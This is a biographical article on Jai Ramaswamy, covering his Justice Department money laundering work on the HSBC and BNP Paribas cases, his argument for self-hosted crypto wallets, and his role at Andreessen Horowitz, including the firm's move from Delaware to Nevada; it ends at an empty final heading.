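# Jai Ramaswamy: from federal prosecutor to chief legal officer of Andreessen Horowitz

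## Education and Justice Department career

Jai (Jaikumar) Ramaswamy is an American lawyer and the chief legal and policy officer of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He previously spent more than a decade at the US Department of Justice, where he became chief of the Asset Forfeiture and Money Laundering Section. While he was chief, the section settled with HSBC in 2012 and took a guilty plea from BNP Paribas in 2014, and the banks gave up billions of dollars in the two cases. He then ran compliance and risk at two large banks and a cryptocurrency company.

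His career ran as follows. An entry marked "unconfirmed" has no firm date behind it.

- Degrees from Harvard, the University of Pennsylvania and Cambridge (years unconfirmed)
- Two clerkships with federal judges and work at two law firms (years unconfirmed)
- Early or mid-2000s (unconfirmed): federal prosecutor in Manhattan
- Next: the Justice Department's computer crime section (years unconfirmed)
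- Until autumn 2012: principal deputy chief of the money laundering section (start unconfirmed)
- Autumn 2012 to at least mid-2014: chief of the section (departure unconfirmed)
- After the department: Bank of America, Capital One and cLabs, a company working on the Celo cryptocurrency network
- Now: chief legal and policy officer of Andreessen Horowitz

His start date as a prosecutor is an estimate. a16z says he spent over a decade at the Justice Department, and he was still there in mid-2014.

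### Education and first posts

According to a16z, Ramaswamy studied government and economics at Harvard and law at the University of Pennsylvania, and earned a doctorate in social and political science at Cambridge. *Jaikumar Ramaswamy*, a Federalist Society speaker biography from his time at cLabs, lists the same degrees. The society, an association of conservative and libertarian lawyers, notes that speakers mostly supply their own biographies, so this is weak confirmation. Neither biography dates the degrees or gives his thesis topic.

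Before becoming a prosecutor, Ramaswamy clerked for Gerard Lynch, then a judge on the federal trial court in Manhattan, and for Dennis Jacobs on the Second Circuit, the appeals court above it. He also worked as a litigation associate in the New York offices of Cravath, Swaine & Moore and Covington & Burling. These details come from an author's note in *Money Laundering and Forfeiture* (2013), an issue of the United States Attorneys' Bulletin, the Justice Department's journal for federal prosecutors.

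He joined the department as an assistant US attorney in the Southern District of New York, based in Manhattan, and worked on white-collar crime. He then moved to the Computer Crime and Intellectual Property Section in Washington, where, according to the Federalist Society, he pursued cybercriminal syndicates and supported the protection of critical infrastructure. None of these biographies names a case that he tried. The court record of his work begins with his time as a supervisor in the money laundering section. The department has since renamed that section and describes its work under the new name in *Money Laundering and Asset Recovery Section (MLARS)*.

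### The laws behind the bank cases

Ramaswamy opened the 2013 issue of the United States Attorneys' Bulletin with a three-page overview of his section's tools. He wrote it for prosecutors who, in his view, often avoided forfeiture law because they found it too complicated.

The Bank Secrecy Act, the main US anti-money-laundering law, requires financial institutions to run programmes that detect and prevent laundering, and to report large cash transactions and suspicious activity. Regulators handle most enforcement, but wilful violations are also crimes, and Ramaswamy singled out the renewed use of those criminal penalties as notable. Over the previous decade, he wrote, prosecutors had collected more than $1.69 billion in forfeitures for violations of the Act.

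Prosecutors have less to prove under the Bank Secrecy Act than in an ordinary money laundering case. The FBI supervisor Douglas Leff explained in the same issue that a money laundering conviction requires them to show that the money came from one of a long list of crimes, that the defendant knew it came from some felony, and that the defendant moved it to hide it or to promote a crime. The Act requires none of this. A bank that wilfully runs an ineffective compliance programme has committed the offence, whether or not anyone there wanted to help a drug cartel.

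Forfeiture is the legal taking of money or property tied to a crime. In *Asset Forfeiture And Money Laundering*, the Justice Department says forfeiture is meant to disrupt crime and deprive criminals of their proceeds and tools. In an introduction for colleagues, Ramaswamy traced the modern programme to a 1984 statute that Congress aimed at drug trafficking and that prosecutors had since applied to fraud, cybercrime and terrorism. Annual forfeitures grew from about $27 million in 1985 to over $4 billion in 2012, when the department also passed more than $1.5 billion to victims. He urged "the aggressive pursuit of forfeiture wherever possible" and did not discuss the objections to it.

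In one sentence of the overview, Ramaswamy also cited the cases against e-Gold and Liberty Reserve, two digital currency businesses, as examples of the department enforcing money laundering law against new technology. He did not distinguish there between kinds of digital currency.

Sanctions law is a separate field. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the older Trading with the Enemy Act, the government bars dealings with certain countries, companies and people, and a wilful breach is a crime. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) writes and administers the detailed rules. The rules affect foreign banks because banks in the United States process most dollar payments, including those between parties abroad. Prosecutors explained in the Department of Justice's *United States v. BNP Paribas S.A* (2014) that processing such a payment for a Sudanese client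 meant exporting an American financial service to Sudan, which the embargo then in force prohibited.

### HSBC, December 2012

On 11 December 2012 the Department of Justice filed four charges against HSBC Holdings, the London banking group, and its American subsidiary, and agreed to hold off prosecuting them for five years. Two of the charges in the *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* came under the Bank Secrecy Act. Prosecutors alleged that HSBC had wilfully failed to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme and to check its correspondent accounts, which a bank keeps for foreign banks so that they can make payments through it. The other two charges were for wilful violations of the two sanctions statutes.

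According to the department's announcement, which the House Financial Services Committee Republican staff's *Too Big to Jail* (2016) reproduces at length, the American bank kept Mexico in its lowest risk category from at least 2006 to 2009 and failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC Mexico. Traffickers, including the Sinaloa cartel, laundered at least $881 million through the bank. The wider group also allowed about $660 million in payments prohibited by sanctions.

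Prosecutors charged HSBC with having inadequate controls rather than with money laundering, even though the bank acknowledged that the $881 million had moved in transactions that violated money laundering laws. Nine months later, Ramaswamy recommended this approach to other prosecutors.

HSBC forfeited $1.256 billion, made up of the $881 million and another $375 million for the sanctions offences. Civil penalties of $665 million brought the total to $1.92 billion, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of West Virginia's *Historic Settlement with HSBC Bank Leads to Nearly $2 Billion in Forfeitures* (2012). The case of Barton Adams, a doctor who laundered over $2 million through HSBC in a health care fraud, had led that office to the bank. The forfeiture also accounts for most of the "nearly $2 billion" that the 2013 author's note attributes to cases Ramaswamy oversaw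 the year before.

In a deferred prosecution agreement, the government files charges, and the company admits the facts, pays and accepts conditions for a fixed term. If the company meets the conditions, prosecutors ask the court to dismiss the charges permanently. If it doesn't, prosecutors can resume the case and use the company's admissions against it. HSBC promised not to contest its admissions, and the Department of Justice kept the sole right to decide whether the bank had breached the agreement. The department also required the group to pay for an independent monitor for five years. HSBC did not plead guilty, and the settlement did not result in a conviction.

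The department listed its reasons for deferring prosecution as HSBC's acceptance of responsibility, its cooperation, its willingness to settle and the changes it had already made. For example, HSBC's American bank had raised its full-time anti-money-laundering staff from 92 in January 2010 to about 880 in May 2012, and had clawed back bonuses from senior compliance officers. The list doesn't mention the bank's size or the stability of the financial system, but the department said it included only some of the facts it had weighed.

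### Who decided against a guilty plea

Politicians disputed whether HSBC's size had kept the Justice Department from prosecuting it. In July 2016, Republican staff on the House Financial Services Committee concluded that Attorney General Eric Holder and other leaders had overruled the money laundering section's recommendation to prosecute, because they feared the effect on the financial system.

Their evidence is a set of Treasury emails. On 4 September 2012 Jennifer Shasky, then chief of the section, told American and British regulators on a conference call that the department was considering asking for a guilty plea, apparently on Bank Secrecy Act charges alone. Three days later Dennis Wood, an OFAC official, wrote that the section had made an "internal recommendation" to seek the plea and that he expected to hear soon whether senior officials had approved it. On 10 September George Osborne,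 the British finance minister, wrote to the chairman of the Federal Reserve, warning that prosecuting a bank as important as HSBC could lead to financial contagion.

On the regulators' call the next day, Shasky reported that the department's leaders were still seriously considering a prosecution but wanted to understand the consequences first. The American bank regulator said a conviction would force it to consider a hearing on revoking HSBC's US charter. Its British counterpart said even the threat of revocation could cause a global financial disaster. On 7 November Holder joined a meeting in Washington where the department offered HSBC's executives a deferral.

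These emails are strong evidence that the section favoured a guilty plea, but weaker evidence of why the leaders declined to seek one. The staff quote no message in which Holder or his deputies explain their decision, and infer the motive from the warnings and the order of events. The Justice Department had let them read some of its records in private but had handed over none, so the account relies on what Treasury officials heard and wrote down. The account also has a partisan origin, since Republican staff wrote it about a Democratic administration four months before a presidential election. Its cover carries a notice that the committee had not officially adopted it.

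The department's public statements support part of the charge. Lanny Breuer, who headed the Criminal Division, said in an interview on 30 November 2012 that prosecutors needed to know whether a case would harm companies and employees who had done nothing wrong. Holder told senators in March 2013 that the size of some institutions made them difficult to prosecute. In May he complained that people had misconstrued this, insisted that "banks are not too big to jail", and said that the department would bring any case it could prove. Mythili Raman, by then acting head of the Criminal Division, testified that economic harm was never the deciding factor. The department therefore admitted weighing such harm in these cases, but whether it decided the outcome for HSBC remains in dispute.

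The staff's narrative does not name Ramaswamy. Shasky was still chief on 11 September, after the section had made its recommendation, but by early October Treasury officials were writing to her as someone responsible for FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau. Ramaswamy was principal deputy immediately before he became chief, so he was probably her deputy when the section made its recommendation, and he may already have been running the section when Holder offered the deferral. On 9 November, two days after that offer, an unnamed official copied him on an email about finishing the settlement papers that night. The email places him in the closing stage of the case but does not show his view of the decision.

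HSBC won changes to the terms in the month that followed. Under the November draft, a failing compliance score cancelled an executive's entire bonus, but in the signed version it only "could" do so, and only for senior executives. The House Financial Services Committee Republican staff also argued that new wording appeared to protect both the bank and its employees from prosecution over payments for designated terrorists and weapons proliferators that HSBC had already disclosed. This reading is plausible for the bank, but protection for employees is hard to reconcile with another clause, in which the Department of Justice expressly gave individuals no protection for any violation they had committed, including conduct that HSBC had disclosed.

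### BNP Paribas, 2014

On 9 July 2014, BNP Paribas, the largest bank in France, pleaded guilty to one count of conspiring to violate the two sanctions statutes, rather than receiving a deferred prosecution agreement. It admitted moving at least $8.8336 billion through the American financial system between 2004 and 2012 for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba.

Banks in the United States filter incoming dollar payments for embargoed countries and blacklisted names, and the simplest way to get past a filter was to leave the names out. According to the Department of Justice, Sudanese clients asked BNP Paribas to do this, sometimes citing the embargo in the same message, and until 2004 the bank's written policy forbade staff to mention Sudanese entities in messages to American banks. The department said the bank also used cover payments, a form of payment message that concealed the parties behind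 a transfer.

A more elaborate method used the Geneva subsidiary and outside banks that its staff called "satellite banks". A Sudanese bank that wanted to send dollars abroad first transferred them to a satellite bank's account within BNP Paribas in Geneva, where no American filter could catch the transfer. The satellite bank then paid the intended recipient through a bank in the United States, without mentioning Sudan. Employees often left a day or two between these steps so that the authorities could not match them. Dollars sent to Sudan took the same route in reverse.

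BNP Paribas agreed to forfeit $8.8336 billion, but it could count towards that sum up to $508 million paid to the Federal Reserve and up to $2.2434 billion each paid to New York's financial regulator and the Manhattan district attorney. These credits could total $4.9948 billion, leaving at least $3.8388 billion for the federal forfeiture payment. The parties also set a fine of $140 million, twice the bank's gain from the offence. This implies a gain of $70 million, so the forfeiture was roughly 126 times the gain. It was so much larger because the parties treated every dollar that moved as proceeds of the crime, which shows why forfeiture is such a powerful tool in sanctions cases.

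A federal judge sentenced BNP Paribas to forfeiture, a fine and five years' probation on 1 May 2015. In *BNP Paribas Sentenced for Conspiring to Violate the International Emergency Economic Powers*, the Justice Department said this was the first time a financial institution had been convicted and sentenced for violating US sanctions.

Officials attributed the harsher outcome largely to the bank's conduct during the investigation. BNP Paribas knew of prosecutors' concerns from December 2009 but gave them no meaningful records from Geneva until May 2013. It also waited to disclose one executive's dealings with Iran until eight months after the deadline for charging that person had passed. Leslie Caldwell, then head of the Criminal Division, tied the guilty plea to this failure to cooperate fully. The plea is evidence against the broadest version of the "too big to jail" complaint, since BNP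 Paribas was one of the world's five largest banks by assets, but it doesn't show what determined the outcome of the HSBC case two years earlier.

### The a16z account of the two cases

a16z writes that Ramaswamy, as chief, "oversaw the prosecutions" of both banks for Bank Secrecy Act, Patriot Act and sanctions violations. The court papers bear out the verb. His printed name and title stand in the signature blocks of the HSBC agreement and the BNP Paribas plea, and the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of West Virginia listed him among the three officials who filed the HSBC charges. Trial attorneys signed for the section in both cases. When the Department of Justice credited the prosecutors of BNP Paribas in 2015, it named Craig Timm and Jennifer Ambuehl from the section.

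The rest of the sentence is less precise. It uses "prosecutions" for both BNP Paribas's guilty plea and HSBC's deferred charges. The list of laws fits HSBC but not BNP Paribas, whose single federal count concerned only sanctions. HSBC's charges included violating the duty to check foreign correspondent accounts, which the Patriot Act added to the Bank Secrecy Act. Much of the HSBC case also predated his time as chief, since prosecutors gave the bank a proposed settlement figure on 24 August 2012, more than two weeks before he could have taken over. The older Federalist Society biography, which mentions neither bank, makes the more easily supported claim that he oversaw criminal enforcement of the Bank Secrecy Act and the federal money laundering laws.

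## Bank compliance, Celo and the case for self-hosted wallets

After leaving the Justice Department, Ramaswamy worked for banks subject to the laws his section had enforced. According to a16z, he was global head of anti-money-laundering (AML) compliance risk management at Bank of America/Merrill Lynch and then head of enterprise risk management at Capital One. The exact dates of both jobs are unconfirmed, but they fall between his departure from the department, in mid-2014 or later, and November 2019, when he joined cLabs.

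Ramaswamy's job at Bank of America covered the kind of duties that prosecutors had charged HSBC with neglecting. FinCEN's *Requirements for Certain Transactions Involving Convertible Virtual Currency or Digital Assets* (2020) explains that an American bank's AML programme must include internal controls, independent testing, a named person in charge, staff training and procedures for identifying customers. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, banks must also report cash transactions above $10,000 and suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more. A global head of AML compliance risk must make sure the programme works across the whole bank.

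Enterprise risk management covers every serious threat to a bank, from bad loans to computer failures. At Capital One, Ramaswamy concentrated on international risk, according to CoinDesk's *Ex-DOJ, Capital One Exec to Lead Compliance at Crypto Payments Startup* (2019). His biographies list his titles at both banks but not the results of his work, so they offer no basis for crediting or blaming him for particular events there.

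### Celo

On 26 November 2019 cLabs announced that it had hired Ramaswamy to run its regulatory, risk and compliance work worldwide. The company builds Celo, a blockchain, or record of transactions that many computers keep jointly without a central operator. Celo carries stablecoins, crypto tokens whose issuers try to hold their value steady against a currency such as the dollar. According to CoinDesk (2021), it also uses phone numbers to secure users' public keys, the codes that identify their accounts. The aim is to let anyone with a mobile phone make crypto payments.

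A former Justice Department colleague introduced Ramaswamy to the project and later helped bring him to a16z, according to *Jai Ramaswamy*, published by a16z crypto. When he took the job, he told CoinDesk that there was always "a give and take" between extending existing rules to new technology and working out new ones.

By October 2021 Ramaswamy was chief risk and compliance officer of cLabs, and he joined the board of the Celo Foundation that month. On 27 October a16z, which counted Celo among its portfolio projects, announced that it had hired him. While he worked at cLabs, the company had a commercial interest in the rules on crypto wallets, because restrictions could have made a phone-based payments network harder to use.

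### The argument for self-hosted wallets

Ramaswamy set out his position in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Unhosted Wallets*, an essay for Coin Center, a crypto policy think tank. It almost certainly appeared on 18 November 2020, the date CoinDesk's *Coinbase CEO* (2020) gives for a Coin Center piece on the "unintended consequences" of wallet restrictions. CoinDesk counted that piece as part of an apparent campaign to shape opinion. The industry had heard rumours that the Treasury would act before President Trump left office in January 2021.

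A crypto wallet holds a public address, which the owner shares, and a secret private key, which alone can authorise payments from that address. In a self-hosted wallet, which regulators call "unhosted", the owner holds the key. In a hosted wallet, an exchange holds the keys and keeps its own record of what it owes each customer.

Ramaswamy's argument began with cash, which, like self-hosted wallets, lets people pay each other privately. The Bank Secrecy Act dealt with that risk by placing duties on banks instead of cutting cash off from the financial system. In his view, the Act balanced catching criminals, protecting privacy and keeping financial services open to the poor. The Treasury's FinCEN took the same approach to crypto in 2013 and 2019, requiring exchanges, but not people using crypto on their own behalf, to identify customers and report suspicious activity. He argued that restricting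 self-hosted wallets would upset that balance.

He then argued that criminals gain less from these wallets than officials feared. Few businesses accept crypto, so a criminal who wants to pay everyday expenses must eventually convert it to ordinary money, usually through an exchange that has to identify its customers. He allowed for exceptions, such as online drug markets, but called a future in which crypto could generally replace ordinary money "uncertain and remote".

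Investigators can also follow money as it moves on an open blockchain, because anyone can see which address paid which. They don't need to ask a foreign government for bank records, which can take years to arrive. But payments between two customers of the same exchange may appear only in the exchange's private accounts. The blockchain doesn't record names, so investigators have to use other evidence, including exchanges' customer records, to match addresses to people.

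A federal judge and a former prosecutor share his view of the ledger's value. The judge, Zia Faruqui, wrote in an opinion that it was "exponentially easier to follow the flow of cryptocurrency" than that of ordinary money (CoinDesk, January 2021). Khodarkovsky (2023), the former prosecutor, told a House committee that criminals who turn to digital methods leave "breadcrumbs", which investigators can follow in ways that cash and international wires don't allow.

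Ramaswamy argued that restricting self-hosted wallets would make payments harder to trace. A ban would fail because anyone can download the software, and a wallet can be a key written on paper. He compared restrictions to capital controls, which had driven people to black-market currency dealers and hawalas, informal networks of money brokers. If crypto users also turned to informal channels, fewer payments would pass through exchanges, where investigators have the best chance of connecting an address to a person.

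He also opposed making exchanges identify the people their customers dealt with. Those people would have to give personal data to a company they had not chosen and whose security they had not checked. Criminals would use stolen identities or pay others to lend theirs, as they already do at banks. He expected the burden to fall on legitimate customers, especially poorer ones.

His criticism of existing compliance rules drew on his work at the banks. He wrote that banks' monitoring systems typically produce over 90 percent false alarms, which "armies of investigators" have to clear. The government then spends more money sorting through the reports, and the law limits what it can tell banks about what it is looking for. Ramaswamy called this reporting system a "second best solution", which governments needed only because they could not see transactions directly. He concluded that decentralised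 networks, whose public ledgers let governments see transactions, made record-keeping and reporting requirements "unnecessary".

This conclusion goes further than his premises allow. Exchanges can link addresses to names largely because AML rules make them identify their customers. Without those rules, an investigator might follow stolen money to an exchange and still not learn who collected it. Ramaswamy may have meant only that exchanges could drop much of their monitoring and reporting, since elsewhere in the essay he supported action against exchanges that ignored the rules. That narrower claim is easier to defend, although a high rate of false alarms doesn't show that the remaining alerts are worthless.

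### The Treasury's proposal

On 18 December 2020, a month after the essay, the Treasury proposed new duties for banks and money services businesses, a category that includes crypto exchanges. They would have applied when a customer sent crypto to a self-hosted wallet or received it from one:

- **Above $3,000:** the firm would verify its own customer's identity, keep a record of the transaction, and collect the other party's name and physical address.
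- **Above $10,000**, in one transaction or several within 24 hours: the firm would also report to FinCEN.

The proposal treated wallets at financial institutions in Burma, Iran and North Korea the same way as self-hosted wallets. It would not have banned self-hosted wallets or covered payments between two of them, so Ramaswamy's arguments against prohibition do not apply. His objection to collecting strangers' details is still relevant, although firms would have had to verify only their own customers.

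Ramaswamy had likened a self-hosted wallet to a billfold. In *Requirements for Certain Transactions Involving Certain Convertible Virtual Currency or Digital Assets* (2020), a question-and-answer sheet, U.S. Treasury Department officials instead likened it to an anonymous bank account, because only a code identifies the holder. They also pointed out that banks already reported cash withdrawals over $10,000 and kept records of wire transfers over $3,000.

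FinCEN accepted that investigators could sometimes trace crypto but said this was "not a panacea". Tracing becomes harder when many payments run directly between self-hosted wallets, or when nobody can connect an address to a person. Some currencies, such as Monero, also hide much of what Bitcoin's ledger reveals. FinCEN had seen at least seventeen transfers of more than $10,000 in 2017 and 2018 between American financial institutions and self-hosted wallets linked to the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking operation. The proposal would have required reports on such transfers. FinCEN also expected criminals to give false identities, but thought firms' efforts to catch them would produce useful leads.

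FinCEN's figures on the scale of the problem were less convincing. It cited an industry estimate that about 1 percent of crypto transactions in 2019, worth $10 billion, were illicit. It suggested that the true share might be higher, because firms had reported $119 billion in suspicious activity that year, equal to about 11.9 percent of the market. FinCEN acknowledged that suspicious activity is not always criminal, and it noted in a footnote that most of the $119 billion related to activity before 2019. Comparing that total with a single year's market therefore overstates the share.

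FinCEN also cited ransomware in making its case. Criminals use it to lock a victim's data until the victim pays, and they demand payment almost exclusively in crypto. Victims can buy the crypto through regulated firms, and attackers usually convert it to ordinary money in the end, which fits Ramaswamy's view that exchanges are the best place to catch them. In between, however, attackers may move it through several self-hosted wallets, where no firm has a duty to report it.

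The Institute for Security and Technology's *Jai Ramaswamy* lists Ramaswamy on the steering committee of the Ransomware Task Force. The entry gives his a16z title, so it dates from after he left cLabs. It does not describe his part in the group's work or in its recommendations on crypto payments, so his membership is little evidence of his views on those recommendations.

### The withdrawal

The Treasury at first allowed fifteen days for comments over the Christmas holidays, which a16z (2021) counted as six business days in its objection. FinCEN said national security justified the hurry. The industry sent thousands of comments against the proposal, and members of Congress from Trump's own party also opposed it, according to CoinDesk's *R.I.P. Unhosted Wallet Rule* (2024).

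In January 2021 FinCEN reopened the comment period and then extended it to 29 March, according to CryptoSlate's *FinCEN CVC/LTDA Transaction Reporting NPRM* (2026). By then Joe Biden was president. Ramaswamy discussed the proposal with Michael Mosier, FinCEN's deputy director, in *Unhosted Wallets and the Future of Cryptocurrency Regulation* (2021), a podcast from TRM Labs, which sells blockchain analysis.

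The Treasury withdrew the proposed rule on 12 April 2024, according to its *Semiannual Regulatory Agenda* (2024), published that August. CoinDesk dates the withdrawal to 19 August, but the official entry is better evidence. Mosier, who had left FinCEN after serving as its acting director, praised the decision and compared the proposal to limiting people to landlines. The official entry gives no reason, so the withdrawal does not show that the Treasury accepted Ramaswamy's argument.

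### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The strongest recent evidence against his position comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets international AML standards. Its *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) cites an estimate by the analysis company Chainalysis that illicit crypto transactions reached $154 billion in 2025, with stablecoins making up 84 percent. FinCEN's $10 billion figure for 2019 also came from Chainalysis. These totals cover all illicit crypto transactions, so they do not show how much self-hosted wallets contributed. They also do not show whether crime grew faster than legitimate use.

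FATF's findings on North Korea bear more directly on his claim that criminals must eventually cash out. Since at least 2023, the country's main arms-trading organisation has tried to use stablecoins for payments. North Korean entities have used Tether, the best-known stablecoin, in deals for military equipment and for copper used in munitions. Iran has begun accepting crypto for weapons. States under sanctions are therefore already doing some trade directly in crypto, which Ramaswamy had called a remote prospect. FATF says data on the wider use of stablecoins to buy goods and services are limited, so he may still be right about most criminals.

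In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole nearly $1.46 billion in crypto. They moved it through more than 125,000 wallets on the Ethereum blockchain, through services that carry funds between blockchains, and through mixers, which pool users' coins to hide where they came from. Investigators can count the wallets because the ledger is public, but FATF thinks the hackers chose the speed and volume of the transfers to complicate tracing.

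Other findings support Ramaswamy, who in 2020 urged governments to concentrate on unlicensed brokers, exchanges that ignore AML rules, and countries with weak controls. Launderers often turn stablecoins into cash through such brokers and exchanges, many of them in those countries.

A French case from early 2025 supports his view of the ledger but not his conclusion about reporting. A crypto firm noticed a customer sending small, frequent stablecoin payments to an outside wallet. Blockchain analysis linked that wallet to addresses under sanctions for terrorist financing, and the firm reported the customer's identity and transactions to France's financial intelligence unit. The public ledger exposed the link, but the authorities got a name because the firm had identified its customer and reported them.

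Legal scholars have proposed ways to link wallet addresses to names. *Regulating Cryptocurrency Non-Custodial Service Providers Through Bank Secrecy Act*, a law review article, argues that investigators lack useful records because the Act's duties do not apply to wallet providers that never hold customers' assets. Jiang (2026) suggests combining blockchain analysis with a digital identity system, while keeping some of the decentralisation the industry values.

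FATF focuses more on the companies that issue stablecoins. It recommends that countries require issuers to have controls such as the ability to freeze tokens already in circulation or block high-risk addresses. Issuers can do this without knowing who owns a wallet. Ramaswamy's objection that governments cannot control open-source software is weaker here, because most stablecoins have a central issuer that regulators can reach. But his warning about driving users elsewhere still matters. After Tether tokens at addresses linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards were frozen in mid-2025, FATF warned that Iranian users might switch to DAI, a stablecoin with no freeze function.

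## Legal and policy chief at Andreessen Horowitz

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in 2009. It raises money from investors, buys stakes in young private companies and profits if it can later sell those stakes for more. The firm managed a reported $42 billion in mid-2025, according to *Did the DExit Debate Just Hit an Inflection Point* (2025), a post on The D&O Diary, a blog about the liability of company directors and officers. It calls itself the largest venture capital firm in the country.

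Andreessen Horowitz has much of its money in fields where the law is unsettled. In a 2024 podcast quoted by Masnick (2026) in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, Horowitz described the firm as the world's largest crypto investor. A single rule on crypto tokens or AI models can change the value of many of its holdings, so it has a reason to employ its own policy staff.

### From the crypto team to the whole firm

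Ramaswamy joined a16z in October 2021 as chief regulatory officer of its crypto team. The firm said he would lead regulatory work within the crypto funds, with their portfolio companies and with regulators. The colleague who announced the appointment praised his wallet essay.

Ramaswamy was chief legal officer of Andreessen Horowitz by 3 February 2025, according to *Leadership in the Law* (2025), an interview series from the law firm Mayer Brown. Delaware Public Media's *Major venture capital firm leaves Delaware for Nevada* (2025) gave him the same title in July. By 3 March 2026 he was chief legal and policy officer, according to *Andreessen Horowitz's Jai Ramaswamy and Matt Perault on AI Regulation and Innovation* (2026), a podcast from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The firm probably added policy to his title between July 2025 and March 2026.

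He now oversees the legal, compliance and government affairs departments. He belongs to the New York and Massachusetts bars and is registered as in-house counsel in California, according to a16z. Andreessen Horowitz's *AI Policy* page also lists Collin McCune, the head of government affairs, and Matt Perault, the head of AI policy, who previously led global policy development at Facebook. The page says McCune oversees the firm's "political and policy strategy" and Ramaswamy oversees government affairs as a whole, so it is unclear from the page which of them makes the main political decisions.

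The firm's biographies do not name any comment letter or court brief that Ramaswamy signed. He was still at cLabs when the comment period on the Treasury's wallet proposal closed, so the firm's objection to the proposal was not his work for the firm. His name appears on a detailed argument about company law that the firm published in 2025.

### The move from Delaware to Nevada

An American company can incorporate in any state, and that state's law then governs relations between its directors, officers and shareholders, wherever it does business. More than 60 percent of the Fortune 500 have chosen Delaware, according to Insurance Journal (2025), and incorporation fees supply more than a quarter of the state's $6 billion annual budget. A major reason companies choose Delaware is its Court of Chancery, whose judges specialise in business disputes.

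On 9 July 2025, Ramaswamy, Andy Hill and Kevin McKinley announced in *We’re Leaving Delaware, And We Think You Should Consider Leaving Too* that the firm was moving its main business, AH Capital Management, to Nevada. Hill was general counsel for the growth and venture teams, and McKinley worked in government affairs. The firm had previously recommended Delaware to its startups. They wrote that it would still fund Delaware companies, but they hoped the firm's example would reassure founders who feared that investors would object to a move.

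Other companies had already left Delaware. In January 2024 the head of the Court of Chancery, Kathaleen McCormick, blocked a pay package for Elon Musk worth about $56 billion, and she reaffirmed the decision that December after Tesla's shareholders approved the package a second time. Musk moved Tesla to Texas, and Dropbox and Tripadvisor also left. The state's legislators responded with Senate Bill 21. It set out procedures that protect controlling shareholders from lawsuits over deals in which they have a conflict of interest, and made it harder for shareholders to demand company records.

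The firm's complaint centred on the business judgment rule, under which courts presume that directors acted in good faith and on proper information unless a shareholder who sues can overcome that presumption. In some cases involving conflicts of interest, Delaware judges instead apply a stricter test called "entire fairness" and examine whether the deal itself was fair. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote that the exceptions had "begun to swallow the rule". They pointed to cases in which judges had questioned whether directors were independent when they granted huge awards to founders. They also cited a ruling against a company's decision to leave the state, although this example is weaker because, as they acknowledged, Delaware's Supreme Court had reversed the ruling.

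They preferred Nevada's law on three points:

- **The rule itself:** Nevada's legislature wrote the business judgment rule into statute, and its Supreme Court has held that this statute alone governs the liability of directors and officers. In Delaware the rule is the work of judges, who can change it.
- **Damages:** By default, a Nevada shareholder who wants damages from a director must rebut the presumption of good faith and also prove intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law.
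- **Company records:** Only shareholders with at least 15 percent of a Nevada company can inspect its books. Any registered shareholder in Delaware can ask to do so for a proper purpose, though the state has narrowed the documents available.

They ruled out Texas, which also has a statutory business judgment rule, because its courts keep doctrines such as entire fairness.

All three differences favour directors over shareholders who want to sue. Andreessen Horowitz is a shareholder in its startups, but its partners also sit on the startups' boards. According to the post, some were reconsidering serving on the boards of Delaware companies. The limit on inspections would hurt a large fund less than an employee with a few shares. The firm therefore had its own reasons to prefer Nevada, besides its concern for founders.

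The case for Nevada's courts was weaker than the case for its statutes. Nevada elects its judges, and the amendment to let the governor appoint business judges was still only a proposal. Ramaswamy and his co-authors admitted that "more work remains to be done", but presented Nevada as a destination for companies that wanted technical, non-ideological judges.

Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, responded to the post by telling Delaware Public Media that the state had refined its company law over hundreds of years, and that it was a mistake to advise companies to pursue "unknown and untested options". The D&O Diary agreed that the post undervalued Delaware's judges and overrated Nevada's new courts. It also quoted Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, who said the post "literally misstates Delaware law", but it did not include her reasons.

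Jenkins (2025), in *DExit*, called the argument "tendentious" but thought its merits hardly mattered. He had long believed that venture investors who wanted more control over their companies after they went public were a greater threat to Delaware than a mass departure of public companies. He saw Andreessen Horowitz as the first example and expected others to follow.

The change has been gradual so far. A month after the announcement, Delaware still led every other state by a wide margin, according to Bloomberg Government's *Delaware Incorporation Is Still Popular Among IPOs* (2025). In an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Edwards & Chatman on DExit for Dollars* (2026), the law professors Benjamin Edwards and Carliss Chatman counted the firm's departure among several new signs of erosion. Another was an apparent fall in Delaware's share of stock market listings, which they did not attribute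 to the firm. They also agreed with much of an earlier article that had found little serious threat to the state.

### The Little Tech agenda

A year before the Delaware announcement, the firm's founders set out their reasons for entering politics in *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024). They wrote that bad government policy had become the greatest threat to startups, which they called "Little Tech". They argued that startups drive American technology and so support the country's economic and military power. In their account, established companies try to protect themselves through regulatory capture, shaping the rules so that new competitors cannot afford to comply. They expected this to lead to monopoly and stagnation, and cited slow productivity growth as a sign of it. Productivity growth can slow for many reasons, so it does not show how much damage regulatory capture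 has done.

They promised to support politicians who backed Little Tech, oppose those who did not, and work with those in between, regardless of their party or positions on other issues.

*The Little Tech Agenda for AI* (Perault and McCune, 2025), an Andreessen Horowitz transcript, calls for governments to regulate harmful uses of AI instead of the development of models, and for open-source models to remain available. It also discusses the gap between small developers and trillion-dollar companies, and compares nuclear policy with proposals to license AI or ban open-source models.

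Ramaswamy signed neither statement. He and Perault appeared on the CSIS podcast in March 2026 to discuss the firm's entry into politics, its position on state and federal regulation, and ways to make AI benefit society. The episode description lists those subjects but attributes no opinion to either guest, so the documented reasons for the firm's entry into politics come from its founders. Ramaswamy also took part in Andreessen Horowitz's *Who Regulates AI*, a conversation about the constitutional limits on state AI laws.

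### Leading the Future

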